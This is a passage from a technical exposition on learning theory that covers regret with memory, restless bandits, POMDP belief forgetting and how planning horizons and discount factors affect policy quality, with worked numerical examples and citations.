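Making the error ten times smaller requires adding a fixed number of steps to the window if influence fades geometrically, but multiplying the window's length if it fades as a power law. If an action's influence after j steps is 1/j, the influences add up to infinity, and even in a run of a million steps, an error of 0.01 would require a window of about 990,000 steps.

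A fixed error per step would make regret grow linearly with T, so the window has to grow with T. If influence fades geometrically, the window only has to grow logarithmically. At ρ = 0.9, a window of 153 steps keeps the total error over a million steps below 1.

Batching, which gives regret of order T^(2/3) in a bandit with finite memory, also works here, without an explicit window. Earlier batches can now affect every step of a batch instead of only the first m, but they affect the i-th step by at most ρⁱ/(1 − ρ), and never by more than 1. The total effect per batch is at most about 31 for ρ = 0.9 and 557 for ρ = 0.99, however long the batch is. This total replaces m in the regret bound, so the rate is still T^(2/3). If influence instead fades as 1/j², the total grows logarithmically with the batch length, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the regret bound. If it fades as 1/j^1.5,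 the total grows like the square root of the batch length, and the rate worsens to T^(3/4).

### Why small moves and full feedback allow √T

A bandit learner has to jump from one action to another and sees only the reward for the action it chose. Many control problems are easier in both respects. A thermostat setting can change by a tenth of a degree, and an engineer with a model of the room can calculate how well other settings would have performed.

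*Online convex optimization* describes problems of this kind. The decision xₜ is a point in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the loss is a convex function. In *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage*, Anava, Hazan and Mannor (2013) let the loss fₜ(xₜ₋ₘ, …, xₜ) depend on the current decision and the last m. An oblivious adversary chooses the functions. After each step the learner sees the whole function fₜ, so it can calculate the loss for any other choice of those m + 1 decisions. This counterfactual feedback also allows regret of about √T with discrete actions.

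Their result improves the best known policy regret bound for convex losses from order T^(2/3) to √T. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the bound improves from about T^(1/3) to log T.

The algorithm uses the function f̃ₜ(x) = fₜ(x, …, x), the loss the learner would have had at step t if it had always played x. This function has no memory, and the learner can calculate it after each step. The learner then applies *follow the regularized leader*, a standard method that picks the decision minimizing the sum of all past f̃ plus a penalty, which keeps the decision from moving by more than about η per step. For memoryless losses, this method has regret of order √T.

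The learner's actual loss differs from f̃ₜ(xₜ) because its earlier decisions were close to xₜ but not equal to it. A decision from k steps ago differs from the current one by at most about kη. If m = 10, η = 0.001 and the loss depends on the average of the last 11 decisions, that average is within 5η = 0.005 of the current decision. Over a million steps, this difference adds at most about 5,000, or 5√T, to the regret. A larger η would let the learner adapt faster but would increase the difference.

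A learner can limit the extra loss from memory either by making small moves or by moving rarely. Anava and colleagues give a second algorithm that may jump anywhere in the set but usually repeats its previous decision. Its expected regret and number of jumps are both of order √(T log T), and it also handles losses that can change abruptly with the decision.

### Effective memory capacity

Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, extend this to losses that depend on every past decision. They summarize the past in a history hₜ, which changes by the rule

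hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ.

The linear operator A ages the existing history by one step, and B adds the new decision. The loss is fₜ(hₜ). The norm ‖Aᵏ‖ is the largest factor by which any part of the history can survive k steps of aging. For the heated room it is 0.9ᵏ. The *p-effective memory capacity* is

H_p = (Σ kᵖ‖Aᵏ‖ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all k from 0 and p ≥ 1 depends on how one measures the size of a history. The factor k comes from the argument about small moves, since a decision from k steps ago is up to k moves away from the current one. H_p therefore bounds how far the real history can be from one in which the learner had always played its current decision, in units of one move.

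The policy regret is at most of order √(T·L·L̃·H_p), where L measures how fast the loss can change with the history and L̃ measures how fast f̃ can change with a constant decision. L̃ is larger than L because changing a constant decision alters the whole history. The theorem's general form uses H₁ in place of H_p. The smaller H_p applies when the history is a list of past decisions, each aged separately, as in the examples below.

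The table shows the values for p = 2. The last column gives the bound over a million steps, 1,000·√(H₂L̃/L), with L = 1 and constants omitted.

| Influence of past decisions | L̃/L | H₂ | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory length 10 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 8,100 |
| Memory length 100 | 10 | 582 | 76,000 |
| 0.9ᵏ | 2.3 | 14.6 | 5,800 |
| 0.99ᵏ | 7.1 | 496 | 59,000 |

In general, regret is of order (m + 1)√T for memory length m, which improves the earlier bound's dependence on m by a factor of about m^(1/4). For geometric fading, regret is of order √T/(1 − ρ). To derive this, Kumar and colleagues bound H₂ by (1 − ρ²)^(−3/2), which appears slightly too small for ρ near 1. At ρ = 0.9, the bound is 12.1, but H₂ is 14.6. The error is at most a factor of √2, so it doesn't affect the rate.

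Analyzing the fading influence directly gives a better rate than cutting it off after a fixed window. At ρ = 0.99, a window of 917 steps would give a rate of 917√T, while the direct analysis gives √T/(1 − ρ) = 100√T.

Both rates are the best possible in the worst case (for geometric fading, at least when ρ is 1/2 or more). The proof for finite memory divides the run into blocks as long as the window, and the adversary flips a coin for each block to decide whether high or low decisions are good. The losses in a block depend only on decisions up to and including the block's first step. The learner sees the result of the flip only after making every decision that counts in that block, and its next decisions count only under a new flip, so its expected total loss is zero. The best constant decision does better because one side of the coin comes up more often by chance over the whole run. With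 decisions between −1 and 1, a window of 10 and a million steps, its advantage averages about 4,400.

This framework excludes influence that fades as a power law. If H_p is finite, ‖Aᵏ‖ tends to zero, so after some number of steps every history has shrunk at least by half. The same operator applies at every step, so each further stretch of that length does so again, and influence fades geometrically. The argument about small moves still works without the operator, though. If the loss changes by at most 1/k² per unit of change in the decision from k steps ago, the method above has regret of order √(T log T). With 1/k^1.5 the regret is of order T^(2/3), and with 1/k the argument gives no useful bound.

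These theorems also require the learner to know A and B and to see the whole loss function. Kumar and colleagues leave unknown dynamics and bandit feedback to future work. They add that the losses might no longer be convex if the history were a nonlinear function of past decisions.

### Linear control and data that respond to decisions

In *online linear control*, a system has a state sₜ that changes by the rule

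sₜ₊₁ = Fsₜ + Guₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the learner's control input and wₜ is a disturbance that an adversary chooses. The matrices F and G are known. The aim is to do almost as well as the best controller from a class that sets u = −Ks for a fixed matrix K.

Whether the past fades here depends on the controller as well as the system. If the state is a single number and F = G = 1, a disturbance stays in the state forever without control. With the controller u = −0.1s, the state shrinks by a tenth at every step, so ρ = 0.9. Kumar and colleagues therefore assume that the learner starts with a controller that stabilizes the system.

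Choosing K is not a convex problem, because the starting state's effect after t steps depends on (F − GK)ᵗ. The learner instead keeps its stable controller and adds a weighted sum of past disturbances to the input. The state and input are linear in these weights, so the losses are convex in them. The weighted sums can also reproduce every controller in the benchmark class.

Earlier work cut the list of weights off after a number of steps proportional to (log T)/(1 − ρ). Kumar and colleagues keep the whole list, which removes all logarithms of T from the bound. The regret is of order

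√T·√d·κ¹⁷/(1 − ρ)^4.5,

times factors for the size of the disturbances and the steepness of the costs. Here d is the dimension of the state, and κ ≥ 1 bounds the size of the matrices involved. The bound establishes a growth rate and little more. Even with d = κ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and with all other factors set to 1, it exceeds T until T reaches a billion. With κ = 2 it exceeds T until about 10¹⁹ steps.

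The same framework covers predictions that change the data they are about. Parking prices, for example, affect where people park, but habits adjust gradually. If p is the distribution of the data and D(x) the distribution that decision x would eventually produce, Kumar and colleagues assume that

pₜ₊₁ = ρpₜ + (1 − ρ)D(xₜ).

Here the regret grows with ρ only as 1/√(1 − ρ), not as 1/(1 − ρ), so for ρ = 0.99 the factor is 10 instead of 100. When influence fades more slowly, each decision matters for longer, but the factor 1 − ρ reduces its effect at any one time.

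### Constraints, forecasts and moving benchmarks

Real systems often have limits that depend on recent decisions, such as an energy budget over several time slots. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Memory and Predictions*, Abdullah, Iosifidis and colleagues (2026) let both the loss and the constraint depend on the current decision and the previous m. An adversary chooses both in advance, and the learner sees them only after it decides. The benchmark is the best constant decision that satisfies every constraint.

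The algorithm adds a penalty to the loss whenever the learner violates a constraint, and the penalty grows as violations accumulate. Regret is of order m^(3/2)√(T log T), and total violation is of the same order or T^(3/4), whichever is larger. For m = 10 and a million steps, both are about 118,000, ignoring constants. The only earlier bounds for this problem, of order T^(2/3)·log²T, covered the case m = log T. Abdullah and colleagues claim an improvement for T up to 10⁴⁹. Beyond that, T^(3/4) exceeds the earlier rate, but no real run is that long.

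If the learner also has forecasts of the coming losses and constraints, its regret shrinks as the forecast errors shrink. The regret is constant or of order log T with perfect forecasts (the paper states both), and of order m²√T with useless ones. This result requires every loss and constraint to be a sum of linear functions, each of a single decision, and it uses a more restricted benchmark.

Other work replaces the constant benchmark with one that moves. *Efficient Online Learning with Memory via Frank-Wolfe Optimization* (Zhou, Xu and Tzoumas, 2023) reports that the best possible rate for T steps is then √(T(1 + C)), where C is the total distance the benchmark moves. For C = 100 and a million steps, this is about 10,000. The paper's algorithm has a weaker bound that also grows with how much the losses vary, but it avoids a slow calculation at each step and ran about three times as fast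 in simulations.

### Rewards that change on their own

In a *restless bandit*, each arm has a state that changes whether or not the learner plays it. In *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits*, Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues (2012) study arms whose states follow Markov chains that the learner cannot influence. They point out that a learner can often do much better than always playing the best arm.

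Suppose two radio channels are each either clear or blocked. At each step, a channel stays as it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes. Using a clear channel gives a reward of 1, and using a blocked one gives 0. A learner that always uses the same channel averages 0.5 per step. A learner that stays on a channel while it is clear and switches as soon as it is blocked averages 0.7, which adds up to 200,000 more over a million steps. The second learner does better because one reward helps predict the next, even though its actions have no effect on the channels.

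The gain depends on how slowly the channels mix. In this example, the correlation between a channel's states k steps apart is 0.8ᵏ. If the correlation after one step is r, the switching learner earns 1/2 + r/4 per step. When channels keep their state with probability 0.6, r is 0.2 and the learner earns only 0.55, so playing a single arm loses little.

Correlation also slows estimation. For r = 0.8, the average of a long run of rewards from one channel has about nine times the variance it would have if the rewards were independent. The learner therefore needs about nine times as many plays to compare two channels with the same precision.

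The regret a learner can achieve depends on the benchmark. *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) proves logarithmic regret for an extension of UCB1, under mild conditions on the transition probabilities. But it measures regret against the best single arm, so in the example with r = 0.8 a learner could meet the guarantee and still earn 0.2 less per step than the switching policy. Ortner and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy that knows all the transition probabilities. According to a later summary in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (Hira, Boone and colleagues, 2026), regret against this benchmark is in general at least of order √T if the learner sees only the state of the arm it plays. It also reports that Ortner and colleagues' algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

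Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2017), in *Approximations of the Restless Bandit Problem*, drop the Markov assumption and assume only that the rewards are stationary and *φ-mixing*. Rewards are φ-mixing if knowing the whole past changes the probability of any event at least n steps later by at most φₙ, where φₙ tends to zero. Finding the best policy exactly is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known, but they show that a modified version of UCB is effective under some conditions on the φₙ.

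The main difficulty in their proof is that the learner decides when to sample each arm, so the sampled rewards may not mix even if the arm does. In the radio channel example, the timing of plays raises the switching learner's recorded average to 0.7 for each channel, though a learner that always played either one would average only 0.5.

### When the learner cannot see an arm's state

Hira and colleagues consider arms whose hidden states may change differently depending on whether the learner plays them. They identify a class, *self-degrading* bandits, in which leaving an arm never improves its expected condition, given what the learner has observed. One example is a worker whose skill grows with practice and fades without it. In this class, no policy beats the best single arm by more than a constant over the whole run, which makes that arm an adequate benchmark.

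Even against this benchmark, a learner that switches rarely and has no prior knowledge cannot achieve logarithmic regret. An arm that looks bad may have a small probability ε, each time it is played, of moving to a state that gives reward 1 forever. To rule this out, the learner has to play the arm about (ln T)/ε times, which is about 13,800 when ε = 0.001 and T is a million steps. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no fixed multiple of ln T plays is enough.

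The algorithm UCB-NOM plays an arm until its number of plays has doubled and then chooses again. It multiplies the usual exploration bonus by a slowly growing function f(t), and its regret is of order f(T)² log T. A slower-growing f lowers this regret rate but delays the start of the guarantee, because f(t) must first exceed 1 plus the largest *bias span* of any arm. An arm's bias span is its span when the learner plays only that arm. If the largest bias span is 10, f(t) = ln t is large enough after about 60,000 steps, while f(t) = ln ln t requires a number of steps that is about 26,000 digits long.

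A learner that knows a bound on the bias span can use it in place of f. Its regret is then logarithmic, and in the worst case at most of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound includes the number of hidden states.

### Beliefs that forget their starting point

A learner in a POMDP can summarize its history in a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Computing it exactly requires a starting belief and every later observation. If the starting belief soon stops mattering, a window of recent steps is almost as good as the full history.

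Suppose a hidden state has two values and changes with probability 0.1 at each step. Two learners see the same noisy readings, but one starts out certain of the first value and the other of the second. The log-odds of a belief is the logarithm of the ratio of the first value's probability to the second's. After the first possible change of state, the learners put probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first value, so their log-odds differ by ln 81, or about 4.4. Each reading adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the difference stays the same. Each further possible change of state reduces the difference by at least a fifth. After 23 steps the two probabilities differ by less than 0.01, whatever the readings were.

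A learner that keeps only the last 23 readings can therefore start from any belief and come within 0.01 of the correct one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it misjudges the expected immediate reward of each action by at most 0.01.

Older observations can also lose their influence on beliefs because newer readings are informative. If the hidden state never changes but each independent reading is correct with probability 0.8, the majority of the last 13 readings is wrong less than 1% of the time. Neither mechanism helps in the earlier single-flash example, because the state stays fixed and later observations give no information about it.

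Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, study *observable* POMDPs, in which, roughly, two different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to noticeably different predictions of the next observation. Describing the optimal policy of a general POMDP can take an exponential amount of space, because the policy may respond differently to every history. For observable POMDPs, they show that a near-optimal policy has a description of quasipolynomial size, meaning a size like n^(log n) for a problem of size n, which is larger than any polynomial but much smaller than an exponential. Their result is about planning, so the algorithm knows all the probabilities in advance. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) studies the same kind of planning in decodable environments, where a short window of recent history determines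 the hidden state exactly.

Control theorists call the forgetting of the starting belief *filter stability*. In *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, Kara and Yüksel (2020) study how close policies with a finite window come to the optimum. Their *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) studies a learner that runs Q-learning with its window as the state. Under filter stability, the policies it learns are near-optimal.

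Forgetting limits the length of the window, but Q-learning may still have very many windows to evaluate. With two possible readings at each step, there are about 8.4 million possible 23-step windows. If an error of 0.1 in the belief is acceptable, 12 steps are enough, and the number of windows falls to 4,096. A learner that knows the transition and reading probabilities needs no window in this example, because it can store the current belief as a single number and update it after each reading.

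## How far ahead a learner must plan

A learner that knows an environment completely can still choose badly if it plans too few steps ahead. How far ahead it must plan depends on how long its actions affect reward and on how much loss of average reward is acceptable.

### Thresholds in the waiting example

A greedy planner that knows the rules of the waiting example and has just played A will keep playing A forever, as described earlier.

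Another planner finds the plan with the highest total reward over the next H steps, takes its first action, and then replans. Playing A throughout earns H/2. Playing B throughout earns nothing for m steps and then 1 per step, for a total of H − m. Plans that mix the two do no better, so the planner switches to B only if H − m > H/2, which means H > 2m. With m = 10, the two plans tie at H = 20, and H = 21 is enough for the planner to switch. After the first B, the wait for reward is one step shorter, so the planner keeps playing B.

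A planner with discount factor γ values playing A forever at (1/2)/(1 − γ) and playing B forever at γᵐ/(1 − γ). It switches to B if and only if γᵐ, the share of its total weight that falls on rewards at least m steps ahead, is more than 1/2.

| m | Window must exceed | γ must exceed | Planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.9931 | 145 |
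| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.99931 | 1,443 |

The discounting planner usually needs a shorter horizon because it still gives weight to rewards more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away. At the threshold, it gives a quarter of its total weight to rewards beyond the first 2m steps, which a planner with a 2m-step window ignores.

A small change in γ can nearly double the planner's total reward. With m = 10 and a million steps, the planner earns 500,000 at γ = 0.93 and 999,990 at γ = 0.94.

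### A general bound from the span

In other environments, the span limits how much average reward a planner can lose by discounting. A policy that is optimal for discount factor γ has an average reward within (1 − γ) × span of the best possible.

*Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) restates a lemma, published by Wei and colleagues in 2020, that compares discounted values with the best average reward. It implies that if the learner can get from any state to any other, (1 − γ) times the optimal discounted value of any state is within (1 − γ) × span of the best average reward.

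To see why, we can suppose that the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The expected total reward then equals the discounted value, and the run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A policy with the best average reward may earn less than that average over the run because it starts in a bad state or ends in a good one, but its expected total shortfall is at most one span, however long the run is. The discount-optimal policy has at least as high a discounted value, so its expected shortfall is also at most one span.

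The second step turns discounted values back into an average. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that a policy's average reward equals (1 − γ) times the average of its discounted value over the states it visits in the long run. This holds because each reward counts fully toward the value of the state where it occurs, γ times toward the value of the state before, γ² times toward the one before that, and so on, and these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ).

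Combining the two steps gives the loss bound. A similar pair of inequalities in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives the same bound with an extra factor of 3.

In an environment with a fixed reward function, memory length m and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner can produce any record of m actions in m steps. The finite-memory span lemma therefore limits the span to m. It follows that the planner loses at most (1 − γ)m per step, so a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of m/ε steps is enough to keep the loss to no more than any chosen ε. With m = 10 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 1,000 steps, or γ = 0.999.

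A variant of the waiting example shows that this bound is nearly tight. If A gives reward 1 − ε instead of 1/2, staying with A loses ε per step, and the planner switches only if γᵐ > 1 − ε. With m = 10 and ε = 0.01, this requires a horizon of about 996 steps, just below the 1,000 given by the bound.

The variant also shows that a short memory does not limit the horizon needed for an *exactly* optimal policy. As ε approaches 0, the threshold grows without limit, although the loss from falling short of it becomes negligible. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with estimated models. A discount factor high enough for the true environment and for every model the data might produce generally corresponds to a very long horizon, which the usual measures of difficulty do not bound.

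Properties other than the span can also make short horizons safe. Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify several in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. Some depend only on the rewards and some only on the transitions.

### How a planner with a fixed window can postpone forever

The span bound does not carry over to planners that use a fixed window. Consider an environment with m = 1 and three actions:

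| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 0 |
| Collect | 1 if the previous action was prepare, otherwise 0 |
| Wait | 0 if the previous action was collect, otherwise 0.1 |

Alternating between prepare and collect averages 0.5 per step. Suppose a planner has just waited and looks three steps ahead. The plan "wait, prepare, collect" earns 1.1, while "prepare, collect, wait" earns 1, so it waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never prepares and earns 0.1 per step forever.

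The same happens with every odd window, even one of 1,001 steps. An odd window has one step left over after the pairs of prepare and collect, and the best plan spends that step waiting at the start. A discounting planner avoids this problem with any γ above 1/9. Its plan is still the best one at the next step, so it does not keep postponing.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes this as a general weakness of moving windows, which can make agents change their minds. He notes that chess programs use such windows but add a heuristic reward for the final position. An accurate estimate of each final situation's value would also solve the problem in the example above.

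Randomness in the environment can also limit how far ahead a learner must plan. Suppose that after any action in any state, the next state comes from one fixed distribution with probability at least β. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical result that each further step of planning then multiplies differences between value estimates by at most 1 − β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a planner with a window of H steps therefore loses at most (1 − β)^(H−1) per step.

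With β = 0.1, a window of 45 steps keeps the loss below 0.01. The span can be as large as 1/β = 10, so the discounting bound requires a horizon of 1,000 steps for the same guarantee. If the planner must estimate values by sampling, a deeper search reduces the error from the end of the window but requires more samples. Roger and colleagues analyze this tradeoff for a planner that stays close to a policy known to mix well.

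### Bounds that use the mixing time

Many results on planning horizons use the mixing time instead of the span. Jin and Sidford (2021), in *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, assume that every policy has a mixing time of at most t_mix. By reducing the problem to a discounted one, they find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, using about t_mix/ε³ samples of each action in each state.

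*Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (2022) shows that the span is at most a constant times the mixing time, with a constant of 4 in its main lemma. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) reports a suspected missing factor of 2 in the lemma's proof, and proves separately that discounted values differ by at most three times the mixing time. With either constant, the loss from discounting is at most a constant times (1 − γ) times the mixing time, so a planner can use a short horizon in an environment that mixes quickly.

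The span bound covers more environments than bounds that require every policy to mix. In the waiting example, the span is only m, but a policy that alternates between A and B has an infinite mixing time, because its action at every later step depends on which action it took first. Those bounds therefore do not apply. The same problem arises whenever the state is just a record of the last m actions, with m at least 1.

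The span can also be much smaller than the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* gives an example with two states, x and y. The environment moves from x to y with probability 1/D and always returns from y to x at the next step. The diameter is D, but if the reward is 1 in y and 0 in x, the span is D/(D + 1). This is below 1 however large D is, so the planner doesn't need a long horizon.

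### Why the right discount factor is usually unknown

Every finite MDP has a critical discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy also maximizes average reward. Naik and colleagues argue that this fact has little practical use. The critical value depends on how long actions take to affect reward, which the learner does not know in advance. Setting the discount factor very close to 1 to be safe makes many learning algorithms unstable.

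If the memory length m of an environment is known, a horizon of m/ε is enough. But without a bound on m, a learner in the waiting example cannot know whether its horizon is long enough to make B worthwhile.

Naik and colleagues also object to discounting when a learner can represent only some policies. In the waiting example with m = 10 and γ = 0.9, suppose the learner can only play A forever or B forever. If its last action was A, playing A has a discounted value of 5 and playing B about 3.5. If its last ten actions were all B, playing A is still worth 5 but playing B is worth 10. Neither policy is better in both situations, so discounted value does not identify a best one. B has the higher average reward in both, 1 compared with 1/2 for A. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing average reward directly. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward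 optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, also consider discounting problematic where the task gives no reason for it.

Hutter compares the two criteria for any sequence of rewards and any decreasing discount weights with a finite sum. If the average reward since the start and the normalized discounted value of the future both converge, they converge to the same limit, so the choice between them might seem unimportant.

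But this result doesn't compare the rewards a learner receives with those it could have received. In the waiting example, the planner with γ = 0.9 plays A forever, so its average reward and its normalized discounted value are both 1/2, which is half the available reward.

The limits may also fail to exist. Suppose rewards alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, with each run one step longer than the last. The average reward tends to 1/2, but with a fixed γ the normalized discounted value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the planner's effective horizon. Hutter also studies discount weights whose horizon grows with time.

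Some algorithms try to find a suitable horizon while learning. Jin, Blanchet and colleagues propose a version of Q-learning that adapts its discount factor as it runs, without knowing the mixing time. *EVAL* (2025) learns an average-reward policy directly and can also estimate the mixing time, which a designer could use to choose γ. According to that paper, the discounting horizon must be longer than the mixing time, but the amount of computation grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so an unnecessarily long horizon wastes computation.

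### Changing the reward instead of the horizon

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated one-legged robot with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and measured its total undiscounted reward. The reward was highest at a discount factor of about 0.99. At lower values the robot didn't plan far enough ahead, and at higher values learning became unstable.

Tessler and Mannor's method keeps the short horizon but trains the planner on a different reward function. It observes the total rewards of past episodes and learns a substitute reward whose discounted sums rank those episodes in the same order. They prove that such a substitute exists for any γ above 0 when episodes have a fixed maximum length, although the substitute may have to depend on the step number. The proof does not extend to γ = 0, so this method cannot turn every problem into a bandit.

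One test uses a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the planner reaches a goal, except in a central puddle, where each step gives −0.5. With these rewards and γ below about 0.7, the planner stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11, compared with −6.5 for the best route. A suitable substitute reward makes even this planner prefer the best route. Finding that substitute still requires information about later rewards, which here comes from the total rewards of whole episodes.

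### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

So far, the planner has known the environment exactly. If it uses a model estimated from data, a longer horizon can make its choices worse.

Suppose two actions give immediate rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and each leads with probability 1/2 to a good state, which adds 10 to later reward. The first action is better. But if a planner estimates each probability from 20 tries, the second action has the higher estimated total reward about 44% of the time, because just one more success than the first action raises its estimated later reward by 0.5, which outweighs the 0.1 difference in immediate reward. A greedy planner that knows the immediate rewards always chooses correctly here because it ignores the unreliable estimates.

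Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare this to overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom fits the noise in its data. They fix the reward function and count the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, unless two actions tie. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least K^(S−2) of the K^S possible policies, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With ten states (S) and two actions (K), that is at least 256 of 1,024. A planner with a longer horizon chooses from more policies, so it is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

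Their bound on the planner's loss has two parts. Let γ_eval be the discount factor that defines the task and γ the one the planner uses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples of each action in each state, the loss in discounted value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2/(1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2SK|Π|/δ)/(2n)),

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first part is the loss from looking less far ahead and falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ therefore tends to be lower when data are scarce.

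The bound predicts the direction of this effect better than its size. Suppose γ_eval = 0.99 and there are ten states and two actions, with 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted. The loss can never exceed 100. With about 10,900 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of 10 steps, where it equals 95. It is lowest at the full horizon of 100 steps only once there are about 1.1 million samples of each, and it still guarantees only a loss of at most 50.

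In experiments, much smaller data sets were enough to learn good policies. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. Although γ_eval was 0.99, the best γ averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data in almost all MDPs. The random transitions in these MDPs mix quickly, so planning over a shorter horizon loses little. In the waiting example with m = 10, any γ in that range would keep the planner on A.

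A related effect appears when the model is accurate but the planner has time to sample only some possible futures. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a tree-search algorithm, on a task where a robot collects rocks. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

They suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, which builds a policy from part of the data and tests it on a model built from the rest. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. However, a model built from a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

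*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends this analysis to a series of related tasks. The planner combines data from the current task with the average model from earlier ones. If transition probabilities typically differ by about 0.1 between tasks, after many tasks the planner gives the earlier average a weight of about 95% with 5 samples from the current task, and 9% with 1,000. As the model becomes more accurate, the planner can use a longer horizon.

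A long horizon does not always require much data, however. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) studies a planner that knows an upper bound B on the span and sets its horizon to about B/ε. This planner needs only on the order of B/ε² samples of each action in each state. Earlier analyses implied B/ε³, because they assumed that model errors could affect values across the whole horizon. When states differ in value by at most about B, an error in the next state's probability has only a limited effect on the estimated values. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, this reduces the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

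### The effective horizon

Learners that explore at random can sometimes solve tasks with hundreds of steps, although in the worst case they must try exponentially many action sequences. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tries to explain when they succeed. The *effective horizon* measures how far ahead a learner must search if it estimates the rewards beyond that point by acting at random.

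The definition uses a simple algorithm, GORP, for environments without randomness and with episodes of L steps. At each step, it does the following:

1. Try every sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the end of the episode. Repeat this n times and average the total rewards.
3. Choose the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and move on to the next step.

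There are Kᵏ sequences, so the procedure takes about L²Kᵏn steps. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_K n for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If we call it h, the procedure takes about L²Kʰ steps. With two actions, using eight random continuations instead of one adds as many steps as searching three actions further ahead.

If only one sequence of actions in the episode gives a reward, the effective horizon is about L, and the learner has to try nearly every sequence. If every correct action adds 1 to the reward, the effective horizon is close to 1, apart from logarithmic terms. It stays the same if these rewards arrive at the end of the episode, because the random continuations reach the end and show the benefit of a correct first action. With rewards delayed this way, a planner that ignored everything beyond a fixed window would need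 a window of L steps.

Random continuations help less in the waiting example. Suppose m = 10 and episodes are long. A random continuation earns about 1 more after ten B's than after an A, because the learner may happen to play B a few more times. Starting with k B's is then worth about k − 10 + 1, compared with k/2 for k A's. With accurate estimates, GORP therefore needs k to be at least 19, only slightly less than the 21 a window planner needs. It must then try about 524,000 sequences at each step.

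Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and small grid worlds. They calculated every state and transition in each environment, and some had tens of millions of states. In 104 of the environments, it was optimal to choose the action that would have the highest expected total reward if all later actions were random, so k = 1 was enough with accurate estimates. This held in 80 of the 95 environments that the standard algorithm PPO solved within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 that it did not.

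The next table shows how well several bounds predicted the number of steps that PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, needed in the environments they solved. The error is the median factor by which the bound differed from the actual number.

| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Error, PPO | Error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
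| Fixed planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon ranked the environments by learning time most accurately, although the bound based on the number of states and actions was closer to the actual learning times. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would find an optimal policy within five million steps. When Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, it predicted the resulting change in learning time better than the fixed planning window did for PPO (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20), but worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

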